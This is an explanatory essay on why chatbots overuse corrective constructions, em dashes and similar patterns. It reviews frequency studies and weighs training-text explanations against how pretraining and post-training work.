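# Why language models repeat the same rhetorical patterns, and what it would take to stop them

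## The patterns and how a language model learns to write

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeat a small stock of words, punctuation marks and sentence shapes far more often than people do in the same kind of text. One such pattern rejects one description and asserts another. A chatbot announcing a new bakery may write, "This isn't just bread. It's a love letter to the neighborhood." Asked about a slow website, it may reply, "The problem isn't your server; it's your database." A condolence note may include the line "Grief is not a problem to solve, but a landscape to cross." These examples are invented, but most people who use chatbots will have seen similar sentences.

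The sentence shape is old and respectable. In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (The Atlantic, 2026), Oremus finds it three times in *Julius Caesar*. The linguist Gorrie, in *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, adds examples from John F. Kennedy and the King James Bible. He attributes the problem to constant use, because a figure that should work as a special effect becomes monotonous when it appears in every other paragraph. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with expertise in writing, language and related fields what makes a text "slop", the popular word for low-grade AI writing. Seven named repetition, as many as named factual errors, and only irrelevance came up more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about a much odder verbal habit, likewise says that a single "little goblin" in an answer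 could be charming.

A pattern that annoys a reader only occasionally will probably do so at least once in a text that repeats it often enough. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines "X rather than Y", a close relative of "not X but Y", in research papers on language processing. Two of the researchers read 1,000 examples without knowing where each came from and marked the ones that annoyed them. Of the examples from 2026 papers, many of which were probably written with a model's help, one reader marked 11.5 percent and the other 8.3 percent, and they seldom marked the same ones. Suppose that each use annoys a reader with probability p, independently of the others. A paper with k uses then contains at least one annoying use with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The median 2026 paper has six uses, so for the first reader the probability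 is 1 − 0.885^6, or about 52 percent. Across all the 2026 papers, the study's figure is 51 percent for one reader and 42 percent for the other, compared with about 1 percent or less for papers from 2019. The readers knew what the study was looking for, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Models that repeat a pattern also use it where it serves no purpose. "Not X, but Y" is useful when there is something to correct. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer fault, where "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has just replaced the processor and seen no improvement. The first half of that sentence is unneeded if nobody has mentioned the processor, or if the answer has already ruled it out. Peng and colleagues sorted 307 uses of the equivalent Mandarin construction by five commercial models according to whether the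 correction was needed, with a language model doing the first round of labeling. Only four uses were faulty, but just over half were correct and unneeded. A reader can overlook one unneeded correction, but after several the writer seems to be arguing against claims nobody made.

### The main patterns

A habitual pattern is a word, punctuation mark or construction that a model uses markedly more often than people do in the same kind of text. The rate at which people use a pattern, called the human baseline, varies widely by genre, so a rate that would pass unnoticed in a polemical essay would look very strange in an encyclopedia. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counted 1.2 emphatic corrections per 10,000 words in a sample of Wikipedia and 17.2 in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*.

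The best-known pattern is the corrective construction, which rejects one description and asserts another. Its simplest version is "It's not X, it's Y", which models often split into two sentences. In "not only X but Y", the second description adds to the first without canceling it, and in "X, not Y" and "X rather than Y", the rejected description comes last. Oremus also lists "No A, no B, just C", which seems especially common in AI-generated fiction. The construction had no agreed name before chatbots made it noticeable, and it now has several. "Negative parallelism" is the most popular, according to Oremus. Scholars use "antithesis" or "metalinguistic negation", which fit some versions better than others, and a product manager at OpenAI called it "contrastive phrasing". Boggia prefers "epanorthosis", the Greek rhetorical term for a speaker's self-correction.

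Em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, are almost as notorious. According to a guide by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, quoted by FlowingData, models use them where people would more likely use a comma, a colon or parentheses. Models also tend to group things in threes, a pattern Gorrie calls by its classical name, tricolon. When Gorrie asked Claude for a letter persuading a friend to move to another city, Claude described a district of Portland as "walkable, eclectic, and full of character".

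Language models also favor certain words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, listed 21, including "delves", "underscores", "intricate" and "showcasing". Such lists soon go out of date. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, tested eighteen newer models on everyday writing tasks. The typical model used "delve" no more than people do, but every model still greatly overused the em dash.

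### How a model learns to write

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. After "The problem isn't your", for instance, "server" might get 4 percent and "fault" 9 percent, with the rest spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage.

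Pretraining, the first stage, sets these probabilities. The developer gathers a very large body of text, and a training program runs through it, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. The program minimizes the average of −log P(next token), which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text for each context. If "but" comes next 3 percent of the time in a given context, the best prediction is 3 percent. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with more questions, as a worksheet would.

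Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into a useful assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers training on example answers, then reward models and the methods that use preferences.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, still by predicting the next token. People write some of these examples and models write others. OpenAI describes using its own models' outputs as examples, so one model's habits can pass to its successor.

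In preference training, a rater, who may be a person or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many such choices can train a separate reward model to score answers, with the chosen ones scoring above the rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. With either method, the rater judges the whole answer and doesn't have to explain the choice, so training can reinforce incidental features of the preferred answers along with the qualities that made them better. Length is the best-studied example. Raters tend to favor longer answers, and models become wordier.

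Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a model's output with an automatic check that doesn't measure prose style. For example, the check may test whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether a computer program passes its tests.

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Researchers can count a pattern in the base model and again after each later stage to see where it becomes more frequent. Two of the studies above used Tülu 3, an open model family with checkpoints from after each stage of post-training. Peng and colleagues followed it from the base model through supervised fine-tuning to DPO, while Zamaraeva and colleagues followed it from the supervised fine-tuned model through DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

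A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a procedure called decoding picks one. Decoding may always take the most probable token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely candidates. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. Decoding does not change earlier tokens, although a model can write a draft and then a second version after it.

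A system prompt contains instructions that the developer or operator places before a conversation, such as "Answer briefly and avoid em dashes." The model processes it as the beginning of the text. It shifts the probabilities of everything that follows in that conversation but does not change the model's weights.

### What "overrepresented in the training text" can mean

The usual explanation for why language models repeat certain patterns is that those patterns are overrepresented in their training text. This could mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

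The frequency claim, that a pattern is common in the training text, explains little about why models overuse em dashes and corrective constructions. Both are surely common in the training text, since they are common in English, but a model that had absorbed ordinary English would use them about as often as ordinary English does. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke finds the argument that models use em dashes because they are abundant in normal text "fairly unconvincing".

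However, a developer's collection of text is not a random sample of human writing, and the selection claim is that it contains more of the pattern than ordinary writing does. Boggia suspects that the cause is the large share of advertising copy and motivational posts on the web, which often use emphatic corrections, but concedes that this explanation is only plausible and that the effect still needs to be measured. The Wikipedia guide attributes the em dashes to novels. If the selection claim is right, a model could use the pattern more often than people ordinarily do just by reproducing its sources accurately.

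The excess claim is that the model produces more of the pattern than its own training text contains. Some invented numbers show how this differs from a skewed selection. Say that people use a corrective construction twice per 10,000 words in a certain genre, that the developer's texts in that genre contain four, and that the model writes twelve. The model's rate is then six times the human baseline, and the ratio splits into two factors:

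model rate / human baseline = (training-text rate / human baseline) × (model rate / training-text rate)

12/2 = (4/2) × (12/4), or 6 = 2 × 3

The skewed selection accounts for the factor of two, but frequency alone does not explain the factor of three. Pretraining moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its text, so a model that learned those frequencies perfectly and drew its tokens in proportion would write about four corrections per 10,000 words in that genre. To get from four to twelve, something must amplify the pattern after pretraining. One place this could begin is the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, a separate and far smaller collection with its own rate for every pattern. Outsiders can seldom calculate either factor for commercial models, because the companies don't release their pretraining text.

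### Three explanations

Oremus found no one who could say for certain why chatbots favor the corrective construction, but reports three theories, which also apply in varying degrees to the other patterns. The training-text explanation is that models learned from writing that is full of these patterns. The reward explanation is that raters and reward models slightly favor answers with these patterns, perhaps because a correction seems insightful, and that training turns this slight preference into a strong habit. The generation explanation is that a model produces one token at a time, and saying first what a thing isn't is an easy way to put off the harder choice of a word for what it is.

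## How much more often models use them than people do

Depending on the study, language models use the corrective construction anywhere from a fifth as often as people do to about 18 times as often. The estimates vary partly because models differ, and partly because researchers have counted different versions of the construction and compared the models' writing with very different samples of human writing.

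### Counts from companies and the web

The financial weekly Barron's searched press releases, regulatory filings and transcripts of analyst calls for "it's not just X, it's Y". The Decoder reports that the phrase appeared in about 46 documents in 2022, about 49 in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), two companies that had used it, Citizens Financial Group and Synopsys, told Barron's that their communications teams write with AI assistance. But Barron's counted documents, and that count would rise if there were more documents to search, even if nobody's style had changed. It also doesn't measure how often a model uses the phrase.

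Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reports rates for pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. Negative parallelism rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 2.36 at the start of 2026, which is still only about one use in 4,200 words. Em dashes rose from 5.79 to 11.19. The starting figure for negative parallelism is doubtful, because two thirds of the increase had happened by mid-2023, when the rate was 1.88 and fewer than 3 percent of .com pages showed signs of AI authorship. That first figure probably rests on few pages, since the rates cover only pages published after ChatGPT's release, according to the chart notes in Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*. Since mid-2023, negative parallelism has grown by about a quarter, while em dashes have more than doubled.

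Both counts mix human and machine writing. For models alone, Oremus reports that Pangram, an AI-detection software company, estimates that "not just X but Y" is three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. Oremus does not describe the sample or genre behind the estimate. Pangram has also announced a tool that highlights phrases the company finds hundreds or thousands of times more often in AI text than in human text. The two claims are compatible because people hardly ever write some exact phrases, so even modest use by models produces an enormous ratio, whereas people use "not just X but Y" often.

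Other grammatical habits show gaps similar to Pangram's threefold estimate. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes a study in which Reinhart's team prompted models with extracts from genres such as TV scripts and academic articles, then compared the results with human text. The models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often.

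A 2026 industry study by Druck and colleagues, which Zamaraeva and colleagues summarize, gives a much larger estimate for corrections. It compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine recent models wrote on matching topics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" about 12 times as often as the human writers. That category includes "rather than", "not just", "not simply" and even "does not", so the ratio for "it's not X, it's Y" alone could be higher or lower.

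### Research papers before and after ChatGPT

Zamaraeva and colleagues counted the phrase "rather than", which a program can find almost without error. Their human baseline was 4,744 papers from 2019 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language processing. The phrase appeared 0.134 times per 1,000 words in those papers and 0.993 times per 1,000 words in 1,821 papers from 2026, about seven times as often. The share of papers containing the phrase rose from 36 percent in 2019 to 94 percent in 2026.

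The researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The GPT models worked from 200 papers from each year. The Claude models worked from a subset of these, of which 45 and 46 remained after exclusions.

| Writer | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, 2019 topics | 2026 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors, GPT comparison | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
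| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Original authors, Claude comparison | 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

The ratio depends heavily on which year's papers are the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 used the phrase about eleven times as often as papers from 2019 and about as often as papers from 2026. GPT-6-sol used it 18 times as often as the 2019 papers and about twice as often as the 2026 papers. Many people probably wrote their 2026 papers with a model's help, so those papers are a poor guide to how people write unaided. Academic fashion may also have shifted a little in seven years, but the newer models used the phrase at close to the 2026 rate or above it even when they started from a 2019 abstract.

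The exception is GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whose papers used "rather than" no more often than the 2019 authors did. Its papers were far too short, averaging under 1,500 words when the prompt asked for 6,400, but measuring the rate per 1,000 words adjusts for that. Whatever causes the habit must therefore have affected GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol much more than GPT-4o. The study includes no Claude model as old as GPT-4o, so it can't show whether Claude changed in the same way.

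Close relatives of the phrase moved in different directions. Between 2019 and 2026, "instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 per 1,000 words and "as opposed to" from 0.025 to 0.007, though both can do the same job as "rather than". "Not X but Y" rose only from 0.097 to 0.126, and "not only X but Y" from 0.079 to 0.119. The count for "X, not Y" went from 0.049 to 0.201, but the search program made many mistakes on the older papers, where only 38 percent of a sample of its matches were real examples, compared with 94 percent in 2026. Multiplying each count by the share of real matches gives a better estimate:

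2019: 0.049 × 0.38 ≈ 0.019

2026: 0.201 × 0.94 ≈ 0.189

On these figures "X, not Y" became about ten times as common, a steeper rise than that of "rather than".

### Measuring against the genre

Boggia proposes an index that divides a model's rate by the human rate in the same genre:

EI(g) = D(g) / H(g)

Here D(g) is the number of emphatic corrections per 10,000 words in the model's writing in genre g, and H(g) is the number in human writing of that genre. An index of 1 means the model matches people, and 2 means it uses them twice as often. Boggia had three sizes of Claude write short texts in eight genres, seven of which had a human baseline. The prompts never mentioned rhetoric. A program counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence form "Not X. Y".

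| Genre | People | Models | Index | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

The p-value estimates how often a gap at least this large would arise by chance if people and models wrote alike. Only the gaps in speeches and informal answers meet the usual threshold of 0.05, and they are in opposite directions. In speeches, the two larger models made 37 and 46 corrections per 10,000 words, while the smallest made 15, matching the human speakers. In informal answers, people often qualified and corrected themselves, and the models seldom did.

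Neither result is secure. If there were no real differences, seven independent tests would still have about a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.95^7) of producing at least one p-value of 0.05 or below. Boggia did not correct for this and concedes that neither result would survive a strict correction. The samples are small, with only 17 passages of model-written oratory of a few hundred words each. The human speeches are old, by Lincoln, Jefferson and Theodore Roosevelt among others, so the comparison may partly reflect changes in public speaking.

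What Boggia's program counts explains much of the apparent conflict between the sevenfold and twelvefold figures and the lack of a significant gap in most genres. The program leaves out "rather than" and "X, not Y", the forms that rose most in research papers, and includes "not X but Y" and "not only X but Y", which rose by half or less.

False matches may hide more of the gap. When Boggia tested an Italian version of the program against hand-labeled text, 82 percent of its matches in model writing were real corrections, compared with 17 percent in human writing, where most were ordinary uses of "but". Such errors inflate the human baseline and lower the index. If the English program were equally unreliable, the true index would be nearly five times the printed one (0.82/0.17). In journalism, where the printed index shows parity, models would be making corrections nearly five times as often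 as people, and most of the shortfall in informal answers would disappear. The English error rates may well be different, so this calculation shows only how fragile the finding of "no gap" is.

Em dash use varies even more between human writers. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, GPT-5.4 used 1.43, and two of Meta's Llama models used none. The human baseline, eight published essays, averaged 3.23 but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate was about three times the human average but well below that of the human essay with the most em dashes.

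GPT-5.4 used em dashes less than half as often as the essayists in Freeburg's comparison. This appears to contradict Roongta and colleagues, who found that all eighteen of their models greatly overused em dashes in everyday writing. Different models and tasks may explain part of the disagreement, but Freeburg's essays also contained many more em dashes than typical web pages. Pew's figure for web pages at the start of 2023 is equivalent to 0.58 em dashes per 1,000 words, less than a fifth of the essays' average. GPT-5.4's rate was about two and a half times that of the web pages.

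In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing model text with human text that has a similar purpose and audience. Their review, which covers releases up to October 1, 2026, found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly tied to what the moment requires, so diagnosing one means checking whether the expression fits its context as well as comparing its rate with the rate in similar human text.

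### Needed and unneeded corrections

Peng and colleagues measured how often the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, "not X, but Y", was used and whether it was needed. They gave five commercial models 1,061 Chinese prompts and collected 5,285 usable answers. Their human comparison set combined community answers, examination responses, student essays and role-played conversations. Averaged over four kinds of task, people used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. GLM used it 2.38 times, Gemini 3.41, GPT 4.59, Qwen 6.75 and DeepSeek 8.68, which is 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate.

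The human rate is the weak part of this comparison. It is based on only 38 occurrences, so sampling error alone could move it by about a third in either direction. The people were also answering different prompts from the models. But the search accepted more versions of the construction in human text than in model text, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The researchers asked a series of questions about each use to judge whether a correction was needed. One of their examples is a model's commentary that Lionel Messi won the World Cup title "not because he finally won" but because more than twenty years of effort had earned him a redemption.

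The first question in the tree is whether a use is defective, meaning that it conflicts with the facts, contradicts itself, attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or derails the reader's understanding. The Messi sentence is a little odd, but the researchers did not class it as defective. The next question is whether the two halves form a recognizable rejection and replacement, and they do, since both offer a reason for the title. The question after that is whether anything outside the sentence gives a reason to reject the first half. Nothing does, because nobody had suggested that the title amounted merely to winning, so the sentence counts as optional, meaning correct but unneeded.

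If it had passed, the last test would have been whether the correction settles something still open. A correction that repeats an earlier one fails this test. A use that passes every test counts as substantive. For example, in a victory speech for a swimmer with a long history of injury, the swimmer describes thinking of the mornings of the past years, not the moment of touching the wall. A new champion would naturally think of the finish, and the injuries give this one a reason to think of the mornings instead.

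People's corrections were needed more often than models' were. Of people's 33 uses, 63.6 percent were needed, 33.3 percent were unneeded and one was defective. Of the models' 307 uses, 45.9 percent were needed, 52.8 percent were unneeded and 1.3 percent were defective. The largest difference was in corrections of ideas that nothing in the context had raised, which made up 24.1 percent of the models' uses and 12.1 percent of people's. Models' repeated corrections typically came more than four fifths of the way through the answer, and a third of them followed a summarizing phrase.

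With so few human examples, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the share of needed uses about one time in twenty. People also checked the automatic labels only for the models' uses. Two trained annotators who independently labeled 100 cases agreed on the main category in 77.

Even taken at face value, these shares explain only a small part of the excess. Multiplying each density ratio by the ratio of the shares gives a rough estimate of how much more often models make each type of correction:

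Unneeded: 2.5 to 9.2 × (52.8/33.3) ≈ 4 to 15 times the human rate

Needed: 2.5 to 9.2 × (45.9/63.6) ≈ 2 to 7 times the human rate

If the labeled uses are typical, models use this construction more often than people do for both needed and unneeded corrections. A model that dropped every unneeded correction could still sound repetitive, because it would keep using the construction for corrections that a person might phrase another way or leave out.

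### Which uses annoy readers

Two researchers marked annoying uses of "rather than" for Zamaraeva and colleagues. Of 248 uses from 2019 papers, one reader marked 4 and the other none. Of 652 uses from 2026 papers, one marked 75 and the other 54, but only 13 annoyed both. If they had marked that many at random, they would have agreed on about six, so their tastes overlapped, though not by much. Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. When the same examples came up again unannounced, one reader repeated the earlier label 76 percent of the time and the other 84 percent. Both readers co-wrote the study and neither is a native speaker of English, so other readers might well object to more uses or fewer.

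The uses that annoyed readers were more lopsided in how they presented the two alternatives than the uses readers found legitimate. A typical lopsided example is "meaningful signals rather than artifacts", since nobody would argue for artifacts. GPT-6-sol, without seeing the readers' labels, rated how favorably each passage presented each alternative, on a scale from −2 to +2. In the uses that annoyed the first reader, the preferred alternative scored 2.21 points above the rejected one, compared with 0.86 in the uses that reader found legitimate. For the second reader, the gaps were 1.62 and 0.94.

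Disavowals also annoyed the readers. In these uses, authors qualify the status of their own claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a set that mixed real papers with GPT-written ones, the first reader marked 52 percent of disavowals as annoying, compared with 9 percent of other uses. For the second reader, the figures were 21 percent and 5 percent. The study's coders found no disavowals among the 2019 examples they checked, but classed 28 percent of GPT-5.6-sol's uses as disavowals.

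GPT-5.6-sol's drafts show that how often a model uses a phrase can be a poor guide to how much it annoys readers. Its first drafts on 2019 topics used "rather than" about 15 times as often as the original authors did, yet of 31 uses sampled from its first drafts on all topics, only one annoyed either reader. After the model revised its papers in response to a critical review by GPT-4o, the rate rose by only about a fifth, but 15 of the 36 uses sampled from the revisions annoyed at least one reader. Claude's revisions also annoyed the first reader more than its first drafts did, and that increase largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for disavowals. Models may add disavowals when a reviewer accuses them of overclaiming, though the study did not test this.

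Annoyance was also more than a reaction to text that seemed machine-made. Two other researchers, who had not rated annoyance, guessed whether short passages came from a person or a model. Both leaned toward a model when a passage contained "rather than", but their guesses had little or no relation to which uses annoyed the first two readers. They did no better than chance at telling GPT-written passages from passages written in 2019.

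## The view that the training text explains them

A base model learns to write by predicting its pretraining text, so the obvious place to look for the origin of its habits is that text. The simplest explanation is that the patterns are common in human writing. Others are that the patterns come from the old books or promotional web pages that developers choose to collect, or from text that earlier models wrote. The objection to all of these is that a model trained to predict a body of text should use a pattern about as often as the text does.

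### Patterns that are common in human writing

A post in *ChatGPT's Em Dash Habit*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, makes the common argument that published books, journalism and Wikipedia use em dashes freely, and that a large part of the training text comes from edited sources like these. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, also suggests heavily edited professional prose as a possible source. The forum post adds that a model may "over-index" on structures it has seen often. This would turn a common pattern into an overused one, but the post doesn't explain how it happens.

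Models do pick up sentence patterns in pretraining. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for templates, their term for part-of-speech sequences that recur in a model's output. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template but almost no words. The researchers mainly studied OLMo-7B, an early open model whose developers had published its training data. They tagged the words in a sample of 10 billion tokens from that data by part of speech and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. The list contained 75 percent of OLMo's templates, compared with 34 percent of other sequences chosen at random. OLMo also learned the templates early. At its first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, it already predicted them much better than other sequences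 of the same length.

These results suggest that post-training did not create most of the templates, but don't explain why models use them so much. When several models summarized movie reviews, about 95 percent of the summaries contained at least one template, compared with 38 percent of the human-written texts. The comparison with random sequences is also a weak test. A template is by definition a sequence that recurs often in the output, and sequences common in one body of English tend to be common in others, so templates taken from human writing might have appeared on the list just as reliably.

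More thorough searches are now possible. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds exact matches between an open model's output and its entire training data, which contains trillions of tokens and includes the post-training examples. Researchers could use it to look up stock phrases, but no published study seems to have done so for the corrective construction or the em dash.

A small comparison of two corpora gives little support to the idea that the words models favor are unusually common in training text. In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?*, the student Lia Erisson compared word frequencies in COCA, a corpus of contemporary American English, with those in OpenWebText, a public imitation of a model's training text. The words were often somewhat more frequent in OpenWebText, but Erisson did not consider the gap significant. The check was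 informal, and it could not test the em dash because Erisson had no COCA figure for it.

The OpenWebText figure of 1,622 em dashes per million words, or 1.6 per 1,000, is still useful by itself. The GPT-4.1 essays that Freeburg measured had 10.6 per 1,000, more than six times as many. If OpenAI's training text resembles OpenWebText, the em dash is far more common in the model's essays than in the text it learned from. Essays probably contain more em dashes than the average web page, so genre may explain part of the gap.

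The history of OpenAI's models is also hard to reconcile with the simple frequency argument. Goedecke reports, without showing measurements, that GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, did not use em dashes, and that GPT-4o used about ten times as many as its predecessor. If these claims are roughly right, the presence of em dashes in ordinary English can't explain the habit, because GPT-3.5 learned from ordinary English too. The overuse of "rather than" came later. GPT-4o used the phrase no more often than it appears in 2019 research papers, while GPT-5.6-sol used it more than ten times as often. A single change in the training text would not easily account for two habits that appeared at different times.

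### Why prediction should not produce an excess

Suppose that in a certain context the training text continues with "but" 3 percent of the time, and that the model gives "but" a probability of q. The average penalty that training tries to reduce is then

L(q) = −0.03 ln q − 0.97 ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.03 the penalty is 0.135. If the model overestimates "but" fourfold, so that q = 0.12, the penalty rises to 0.188, and further training pushes q back down. The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero:

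0.03/q = 0.97/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.03

The same holds for every token in every context, and so for whole passages. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly and sampled tokens in proportion to them would write corrections as often as they appear in its training text.

Real models only approximate this, because they learn imperfectly and decoding often discards unlikely tokens. But errors in prediction could make a pattern too rare as easily as too common. Ten of the twelve open-model checkpoints that Peng and colleagues tested used the Mandarin corrective construction at slightly over half the human rate or less, and the rate tended to rise after pretraining.

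The best reply to the objection is that a prompt selects a genre. A model does not write the average of everything it has read. Asked for a product description, it continues in the way product descriptions usually do. Suppose that a pattern occurs in 5 percent of promotional passages and 0.5 percent of all others, and that promotional text makes up 10 percent of the corpus. The average for the whole corpus is

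0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.95%

A prompt that elicits the promotional style will produce the pattern in 5 percent of passages, more than five times the corpus average, even though the model matches its training text perfectly.

Selection can also be partial. If a request for a work email brings out the promotional style half the time, the pattern will appear in 2.75 percent of the emails (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.5%). A reader used to ordinary emails would think the model heavily overused the pattern, although it had only copied the style of another genre.

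Genre selection could have large effects, because human writers differ so much between genres. In the samples that Boggia collected, the rate of emphatic corrections was about 14 times as high in argumentative essays as in encyclopedia articles. But no mixture of genres can produce a higher rate than the genre that uses the pattern most, so selection can't explain a rate above 5 percent in the example. And when the prompt clearly names a genre, the model should use the pattern as often as people who write in that genre.

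Zamaraeva and colleagues told GPT-5.6-sol to act as a language-processing researcher and write a conference paper of about eight pages, with the usual sections of an empirical study. If the training text explained the model's patterns, this prompt should have made it write like research papers. But on 2019 topics it used "rather than" 1.62 times per 1,000 words. Recent papers, many of which contain AI-written text, use it only about once per 1,000 words, so imitating them would not explain the model's rate. The model may drift into another genre even when the prompt asks for a paper, but the frequencies in the training text do not explain that drift.

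### Promotional prose

Boggia suspects that models learned the corrective construction from promotional writing, which includes lines such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia supposes that such corrections attract attention.

The web does contain a lot of this material. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of tokens for each kind of writing in a large English web corpus. Advertisements and commercial sites account for about 421 billion tokens, almost the same as opinion writing and about 15 percent of the total for the nine main categories.

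However, developers seldom train on unfiltered web text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted another web corpus by format, then examined which pages two widely used quality filters kept. The FineWeb-Edu filter selects pages with educational value. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
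|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organizations' news and announcements | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organizations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Essays, memoirs and other nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

The first four rows, which are the most promotional, together fall from 18.8 percent of the corpus to 8.6 percent with one filter and 5.1 percent with the other. Developers have good reason to filter this way. When Myntti and colleagues trained a small model on each kind of writing, the one trained on commercial text was among the worst on standard tests. Motivational posts may survive filtering better than product pages, since many would probably count as personal blogs. Commercial developers keep their filtering methods secret, so outsiders can only guess how much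 of their training text is promotional.

The share of promotional text in the corpus may not matter very much. If it were 5 percent in the worked example instead of 10, the corpus average would fall from 0.95 to 0.725 percent, but a promotional prompt would still produce the pattern in 5 percent of passages. It matters more how often human advertisers use the construction and how readily a model adopts their style for other tasks. Boggia could not measure the human rate, because there was no public-domain collection of advertising to use as a baseline.

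Boggia found that the three Claude models wrote 26.4 emphatic corrections per 10,000 words when asked for promotional text. The highest human rate in the seven genres with a baseline was 17.2. The same models wrote 33.5 per 10,000 words in speeches. If human advertising had the same rate as the models' promotional text, their speeches would still exceed the highest rate that genre selection could explain. But with only 17 or 18 passages in each genre, the difference between 26.4 and 33.5 could easily be chance. Counting corrections in human advertisements would settle much more, and it would not require access to any company's confidential information.

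### Older books

Goedecke proposes a different source for the em dash. A study of English punctuation that Goedecke quotes found that dash use peaked around 1860, at about 0.35 percent of the word count. It then declined until the 1950s and has since varied between 0.25 and 0.275 percent. Books from the peak would therefore have roughly 30 to 40 percent more dashes than modern prose.

Goedecke connects this to a change in how developers gathered text. GPT-3.5, which appeared in November 2022, reportedly didn't use em dashes, but by July 2024 the leading models used them heavily. Between those dates, developers were looking for more high-quality writing. Court filings show that Anthropic started collecting text from printed books in February 2024. According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, the company bought millions of books, cut the pages from their bindings and scanned them. Goedecke assumes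 that OpenAI did something similar. For this explanation to work, the scanned books would also have to be older, on average, than the pirated ones companies had used before. Goedecke thinks this is likely because people mostly pirate what is new and popular.

Anthropic's scanning is the only part of this account on record. Whether OpenAI scanned books, when it started and how old the books were are all conjecture, and Goedecke told 99% Invisible that the theory was "pure speculation". Goedecke also concedes that old public-domain books may have been plentiful in the earlier collections. If OpenAI began when Anthropic did, it had only five months at most to scan the books, train on them and release a model before July 2024.

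The measured rates are a bigger problem for this explanation. The 1860 peak of 0.35 percent is 3.5 em dashes per 1,000 words. A model trained only on prose from 1860 that copied its punctuation exactly would use em dashes about a third as often as GPT-4.1, which Freeburg measured at 10.6 per 1,000 words. GPT-4o's rate in the same tests was 4.1, much closer to the historical peak, but text with 40 percent more dashes can't produce the tenfold increase that Goedecke describes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

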